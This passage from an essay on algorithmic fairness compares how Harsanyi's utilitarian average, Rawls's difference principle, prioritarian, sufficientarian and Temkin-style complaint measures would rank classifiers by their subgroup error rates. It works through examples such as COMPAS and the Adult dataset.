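Williamson and Menon associate Harsanyi with giving every subgroup the same weight. That is right only if the subgroups are equally large, because Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being each person, which weights each subgroup by its size. If the error rate is 5 percent for nine tenths of people and 25 percent for the rest, equal weights give an average of 15 percent, while Harsanyi's weights give 7 percent.

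Rawls objects that the chooser has no evidence for any probabilities and so shouldn't use them. Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid using them. If someone offers you a choice between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses, you act as if the result you choose were at least as likely as the other. Similarly, someone who considers only the worst outcome acts as if it were almost certain. Harsanyi adds that the equal chances can also express a moral principle, that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. This second defence works better for classifiers, because an auditor usually knows the population shares and only has to decide whether to use them.

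Rawls (1968), in *Distributive Justice*, also objects that maximising utility lets gains for the better-off make up for losses to the worse-off, and so treats the worse-off partly as means. Harsanyi thinks this applies the idea of treating people as means too broadly, because giving a scarce resource to someone who would benefit more doesn't use the other person's body or abilities. Still, the average doesn't depend on who bears the errors. If each subgroup has 1,000 people, moving 100 errors from classifier A's first subgroup to its fourth changes their error rates from 10 and 30 percent to 0 and 40 percent, but the mean stays at 15 percent.

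### Rawls's argument for the worst-off

Rawls also imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing their place in it. He argues that they would first require equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and would then allow inequalities in income, wealth and authority only under the difference principle. Under that principle, the better-off may have higher expectations only as part of an arrangement that improves the expectations of the least advantaged.

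Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, distinguishes the difference principle, a standard of fairness, from maximin, a rule for choosing under uncertainty that picks the option with the best worst outcome. He calls them "two very different things", although the principle looks like an application of the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, Rawls later said that the rule alone could not justify the principle.

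Another argument is that nobody deserves their natural talents or their starting place in society. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, considers a society with a more fortunate group and a less fortunate one. He argues that anyone who rejects the difference principle must prefer some weighted mean of the two groups' expectations, and that any weight on the more fortunate group favours it twice, because chance has already favoured it. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, examines a later defence of the principle based on reciprocity, which starts from an equal division of income and wealth.

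The difference principle seems to support minimising the largest subgroup risk. Harsanyi objects that such a rule can impose huge losses for tiny gains. In his example, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer even with the drug. The difference principle requires giving the drug to the patient with cancer. Rawls replied that the principle is "a macro not a micro principle", but Harsanyi points out that a country allocating medical staff among hundreds of thousands of patients faces the same choice.

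The maximum has this problem too. It ranks a classifier with an error rate of 24.9 percent in all four subgroups above D. With 1,000 people in each subgroup, choosing that classifier over D prevents one error in the fourth subgroup and causes 447 more in the others. CVaR at α = 0.5 still ranks D first, at 17.5 percent against 24.9 percent, but it gives the same ranking as the maximum once α reaches 0.75.

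Where necessary, Rawls uses a lexical version of the difference principle, which settles ties by comparing the second-worst-off, then the third, and so on. It ranks D first, then C, B and A, whereas the maximum ties C and D. But if error rates can take any value, no single score can represent this ordering, so the lexical version isn't an aggregator.

### Does the difference principle apply to error rates?

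Rawls limits the principle to the "basic structure" of society, meaning the constitution and the main economic and social arrangements, which shape people's prospects from birth. He doesn't intend it for smaller associations or everyday situations, and leaves open how far it might hold there. One company's hiring model clearly falls outside the basic structure. A score that every lender in a country uses comes closer, but Rawls would judge the whole system of credit and welfare, not the score's error rates alone.

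The difference principle also measures advantage by primary goods, which are things people presumably want whatever else they want, such as liberty, opportunity, income and self-respect. An error rate isn't a primary good, although errors can deprive people of primary goods. Rawls suggests identifying the least advantaged as, for example, everyone with less than half the median income and wealth. They may not be the subgroup with the most errors. If D is a lending model and its fourth subgroup consists of wealthy people with complicated finances, the maximum gives them priority, while the difference principle would prioritize the poorest subgroup. A rule that always uses the poorest subgroup's risk as the score violates law invariance, because the score depends on which subgroup has which risk.

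Rawls gives his other principles priority over the difference principle, and they cover many of the standard examples in fairness research. Decisions about imprisonment affect basic liberties, which must be equal. For jobs, fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same ability and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. This requirement is closer to equal true positive rates across groups than to a low maximum group error rate.

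The idea of mutual benefit also raises a problem. Rawls typically argues that higher pay for professionals may make the economy more productive and so improve the prospects of unskilled workers. In classifier D, the low error rates of the first three subgroups do nothing for the fourth. Rawls writes that a basic structure is just throughout only when reducing any group's advantage would make the least favoured worse off. Taken literally, this counts against D, because raising the other subgroups' error rates to 25 percent would leave the fourth unaffected. But the lexical version ranks D above C, so citing Rawls doesn't settle whether to level down.

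### Claims of subgroups and claims of persons

Harsanyi's argument is about individuals, but Rawls compares representative people in different social positions. He warns that a theory becomes unmanageable if it treats dairy farmers and wheat farmers as separate positions. He mostly recognises only equal citizenship and a person's place in the distribution of income and wealth. Sex and race define further positions when basic rights depend on them. If men have greater rights, for example, the inequality must benefit women and be acceptable from their standpoint. His approach gives some support to comparing subgroups defined by sex and race, but less to dividing the population ever more finely.

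Comparing groups means accepting some trade-offs within them. *Who are the least advantaged?* points out that the difference principle gives the least advantaged absolute priority over everyone else but allows trade-offs among them. A subgroup risk allows the same kind of trade-off, because a model can make fewer errors for younger women and more for older women without changing the error rate for women as a whole.

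If only individuals have moral claims, a subgroup's error rate matters as evidence of the risk that its members face. A woman whose own risk is low has no complaint merely because the rate for women is high. But she might have one if repeated errors about women damage her self-respect, which Rawls counts among the primary goods. This could happen even if the model classifies her correctly.

### Between the average and the maximum

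Many people's judgments seem to lie between Harsanyi's view and Rawls's. Williamson and Menon cite a 2005 experiment by Traub and colleagues on how people trade utility against fairness, in which a rule between the two fitted the data best. Williamson and Menon offer CVaR as one such rule, but the experiment doesn't favour it over other intermediate rules, such as Cousins's power means. The experiment is also evidence about what people believe, which may differ from what they ought to believe.

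Prioritarianism, the view that Derek Parfit discussed in *Equality or Priority?*, offers a moral reason for an intermediate rule. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. What counts is how well off the person is in absolute terms, not in comparison with others. For subgroup risks, we can choose a function g that rises ever more steeply and minimise

p_1·g(L_1) + p_2·g(L_2) + … + p_n·g(L_n)

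If g squares the error rate, cutting a subgroup's rate from 30 to 29 percent lowers its term by 59, while cutting the rate from 10 to 9 percent lowers the term by 19. Levelling down never improves the score under this rule. The rule gives the same ranking as Cousins's power mean with r = 2, so it fails translation invariance.

CVaR isn't prioritarian in this sense, because the weight it gives a subgroup depends on the other subgroups' error rates. At α = 0.5, a subgroup with an error rate of 25 percent is in the tail if the other three have rates of 10 percent, but not if two of them have rates of 30 percent. In *Relative priority*, Buchak (2022) defends a view closer to CVaR, that the good of the relatively worse-off counts for more even though inequality isn't bad in itself. The good of the better-off still counts for something, so the view fits a blend of CVaR and the mean better than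 CVaR alone.

Buchak has also argued that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose a rank-weighted rule of this kind. Weithman, in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, objects that her argument gives these people information that Rawls's ideal of impartiality rules out. He accepts that the rule may suit some distributive questions, but not the one Rawls asked. Evaluating a single classifier is a different question from Rawls's, so the objection doesn't count against using the rule for that purpose.

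Roger Crisp's Beverly Hills case is a well-known objection to prioritarianism. Someone can give fine wine either to rich people or to even richer people, and it seems odd that the merely rich should have priority. Temkin (2003) notes in *Egalitarianism Defended* that the case also threatens egalitarianism, and replies to the objection.

The squared rule faces the same objection when all error rates are low. A small improvement counts about twice as much at an error rate of 2 percent as at 1 percent, but only slightly more at 30 percent than at 29. The worse-off subgroup therefore gets the most relative priority where priority seems least important. A prioritarian can reply that cutting a rate from 2 to 1 percent lowers that subgroup's term by only 3, compared with 59 for a cut from 30 to 29, so it would rarely outweigh a serious concern.

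### Having enough

Crisp's own view is that the badly off have a special claim, based on compassion, and that this claim ends once they have enough. Philosophers call this sufficientarianism. It suggests setting a ceiling c on every subgroup's risk and minimising the average excess above it:

p_1·[L_1 − c]₊ + p_2·[L_2 − c]₊ + … + p_n·[L_n − c]₊

With a ceiling of 20 percent, the scores are 1.25 points for D, 2.5 for A, 4 for B and 5 for C. With a ceiling of 27 percent, C and D score zero, B scores 0.5 and A scores 0.75. The order of A, B and C reverses, so the choice of ceiling needs a justification. A sufficientarian could reply that in some applications there is one. A hospital may know, for instance, how many missed cases would make a screening test useless. The rule ranks C and D equally at the 27 percent ceiling, but the hospital could use the mean to choose between them.

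The threshold formula for CVaR contains the same kind of excess. But a sufficientarian fixes the threshold in advance, while CVaR sets it at a quantile of the subgroup risks, so some people always count as badly off under CVaR, even if every error rate is tiny.

The threshold indicators of Monnier and colleagues limit the gaps between error rates, not the error rates themselves. With a limit of 10 percentage points, a classifier with error rates of 1 and 12 percent on two subgroups fails, even if an error rate of 12 percent is acceptable.

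### Inequality as complaints

Temkin's *Inequality* distinguishes two ideas of equality. Equality as impartiality means, for utilitarians, giving everyone's interests the same weight. Equality as comparability is the view that it is bad for some people to be worse off than others. Harsanyi's average satisfies the first idea, but only the second gives us a reason to measure gaps.

After measuring each worse-off person's complaint against one of Temkin's three references, we can combine the complaints by taking the largest, adding them up, or adding them with extra weight for larger ones. The table applies all nine combinations of reference and method to classifiers A and B, squaring the complaints to give larger ones extra weight. The last column lists the deviation measure that ranks classifiers the same way when the subgroups are equally large.

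| Complaint against | Combined by | A | B | Matching deviation measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average | Largest | 15 | 8 | Largest distance above the mean |
| The average | Sum | 15 | 16 | Mean absolute deviation |
| The average | Sum of squares | 225 | 128 | Upper semideviation |
| The best-off | Largest | 20 | 16 | Range |
| The best-off | Sum | 20 | 32 | Total distance from the best-off |
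| The best-off | Sum of squares | 400 | 512 | None described above |
| Everyone better off | Largest | 60 | 32 | Largest distance above the mean |
| Everyone better off | Sum | 60 | 64 | Sum of pairwise gaps |
| Everyone better off | Sum of squares | 3,600 | 2,048 | None described above |

A is always worse by the largest complaint, and B is always worse by the sum of complaints. If the complaints are squared before they are summed, the result depends on the reference they are measured against. A has one complaint and B has two, so A is worse only if its complaint is more than √2 (about 1.41) times as large as each of B's. When complaints are measured against the best-off subgroup, A's is only 1.25 times as large, so B is worse.

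Economists have turned these ideas into formal measures of income inequality. *Complaints and Inequality* derives a class of indices from axioms based on Temkin's principles and finds that they are related to established measures of deprivation and poverty. *Gini, Deprivation and Complaints* (Cowell 2006) also bases its measurement on complaints. The connection with the Gini coefficient is that it too is built from pairwise gaps.

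For Temkin, only the worse-off have complaints, whereas two-sided measures such as the standard deviation can also penalise a subgroup's good fortune. Complaints belong to individual people, so if we add them up, a worse-off subgroup of 1,000 people contributes 1,000 complaints and a subgroup of ten contributes ten. If we take only the largest complaint, subgroup size makes no difference.

### Should one score combine accuracy and fairness?

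Temkin thinks equality is only one value among several, so an overall judgment also has to take account of accuracy. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues that the two should be combined in a weighted sum. For each measure of accuracy or fairness, Kinney imagines a person who cares only about that measure, with a utility function that says how good each value would be. Suppose that all these people are indifferent between two lotteries over the results. Kinney requires the overall score to be indifferent too. By a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955, the score must then have the form

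constant + w_1·u_1 + w_2·u_2 + …

with one utility u and one weight w for each measure.

The penalised objective, mean plus λ times deviation, has this form apart from the signs. But the theorem doesn't determine λ, and Kinney leaves the weights to deliberation. The theorem allows λ to be large enough to reward levelling down. It doesn't even require positive weights, because its condition concerns only indifference. In Harsanyi's argument, equal weights follow from the equal chance of being each person, according to a passage quoted in *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*. That reasoning doesn't apply to accuracy and fairness, because they aren't people.

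Kinney discusses Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's objection that two lotteries can look equally good to everyone in advance and still differ in how fair their results will be. Suppose one lottery gives two subgroups error rates of either 10 and 30 percent or 30 and 10 percent, with equal probability. The other gives both subgroups 10 percent or both 30 percent, also with equal probability. Each subgroup has the same chances in both lotteries, but only the first produces inequality. The higher of the two subgroups' error rates is always 30 percent in the first lottery and averages 20 percent in the second.

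If Kinney's imaginary people represented subgroups, the requirement would rule out both the maximum and CVaR. Kinney accepts that the objection is powerful when the utilities stand for real people's wellbeing, but not when they stand for imaginary people who each care about one measure. The argument may therefore justify adding a fairness score to an accuracy score, but we shouldn't use it to decide how to combine the subgroup risks. Kinney also acknowledges Weymark's result that the overall score need not be a weighted sum if we require only that it rank one lottery above another whenever all the imaginary people prefer the first.

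An example with COMPAS data shows how difficult it is to choose the utilities. Kinney measures accuracy with the Brier score and the logarithmic score. He measures fairness as the gap between Black and non-Black defendants in how often the tool wrongly treats people who did not reoffend as likely to do so. The rates are nearly 44 and 29 percent, a gap of 0.145. Kinney defines utility as 1 divided by the size of each measure, which gives 6.90 for fairness, 2.18 for the Brier score and 1.35 for the logarithmic score.

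COMPAS therefore looks best to someone who cares only about fairness, even though these data became famous as evidence that it was unfair. One explanation Kinney offers is that COMPAS may be even more inaccurate than it is unfair. That doesn't follow, because the utilities depend on the units. Writing the gap as 14.5 percentage points changes its utility from 6.90 to 0.07. Kinney also suggests replacing the utility function with one that penalizes unfairness more heavily. Taking the logarithm of the original utility gives 1.93, which is below the figure for the Brier score.

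A more basic objection is that accuracy and fairness may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. Suppose an auditor can't decide whether A or C is better. If they were equally good, cutting C's error rate from 25 to 24.9 percent in every subgroup would make C better. Yet the auditor might reasonably remain undecided even after that improvement. Kinney's framework assumes a single score, which can't represent this attitude because it must either rank one classifier above the other or tie them.

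The auditor could instead use a range of weights, and call one classifier better only if it scores better at every weight in the range. Suppose deviation is measured as the largest distance above the mean, and the weight λ may be anything from 0.5 to 0.8. Classifiers A and C swap ranks at λ = 2/3, so neither counts as better than the other, but classifier D beats both throughout the range. The auditor could also put some requirements first, as Rawls does with basic liberties, and consider everything else only after meeting them. Harsanyi thinks such fixed priorities are too rigid for real moral dilemmas. An engineer faces a similar choice between a hard ceiling on error rates and a penalty for high ones.

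### Matching the rule to the setting

Monnier and colleagues avoid choosing one theory for every application by starting their guidelines from the pattern of inequality that would be worst in a particular setting. They add that fully justifying such a choice would require experts in the application and in social science.

In their case study of the Adult data, they recommend the sum of pairwise gaps, with sex, race and marital status as the sensitive features. They use the selection rate as the base metric, instead of the true positive rate from their experiments, because they aim to address historical inequality in income. In Temkin's terms, their rule adds up everyone's complaints against everyone better off.

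For COMPAS, where the main concern is wrongful imprisonment, their rule is harder to defend. It scores a system by the share of pairwise gaps between subgroups' false positive rates that exceed a high threshold. Suppose there are ten subgroups of equal size, each with the same number of people who would not reoffend. In one system, one subgroup has a false positive rate of 40 percent and the other nine have 10 percent. In another, nine have 40 percent and one has 10 percent. Both systems have nine gaps of 30 points out of 45 gaps, so they get the same score. But the first wrongly flags 13 percent of the people who would not reoffend, and the second wrongly flags 37 percent.

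Measuring complaints against the average would be worse, because the largest complaint would be 27 points in the first system and only 3 in the second, making the second look fairer. Adding up the complaints against the best-off subgroup gives 30 points for the first system and 270 for the second, which ranks them correctly. But wrongful imprisonment is bad even when it happens equally often to everyone, so an aggregator or a ceiling on the false positive rate would work better here than any measure of the gaps.
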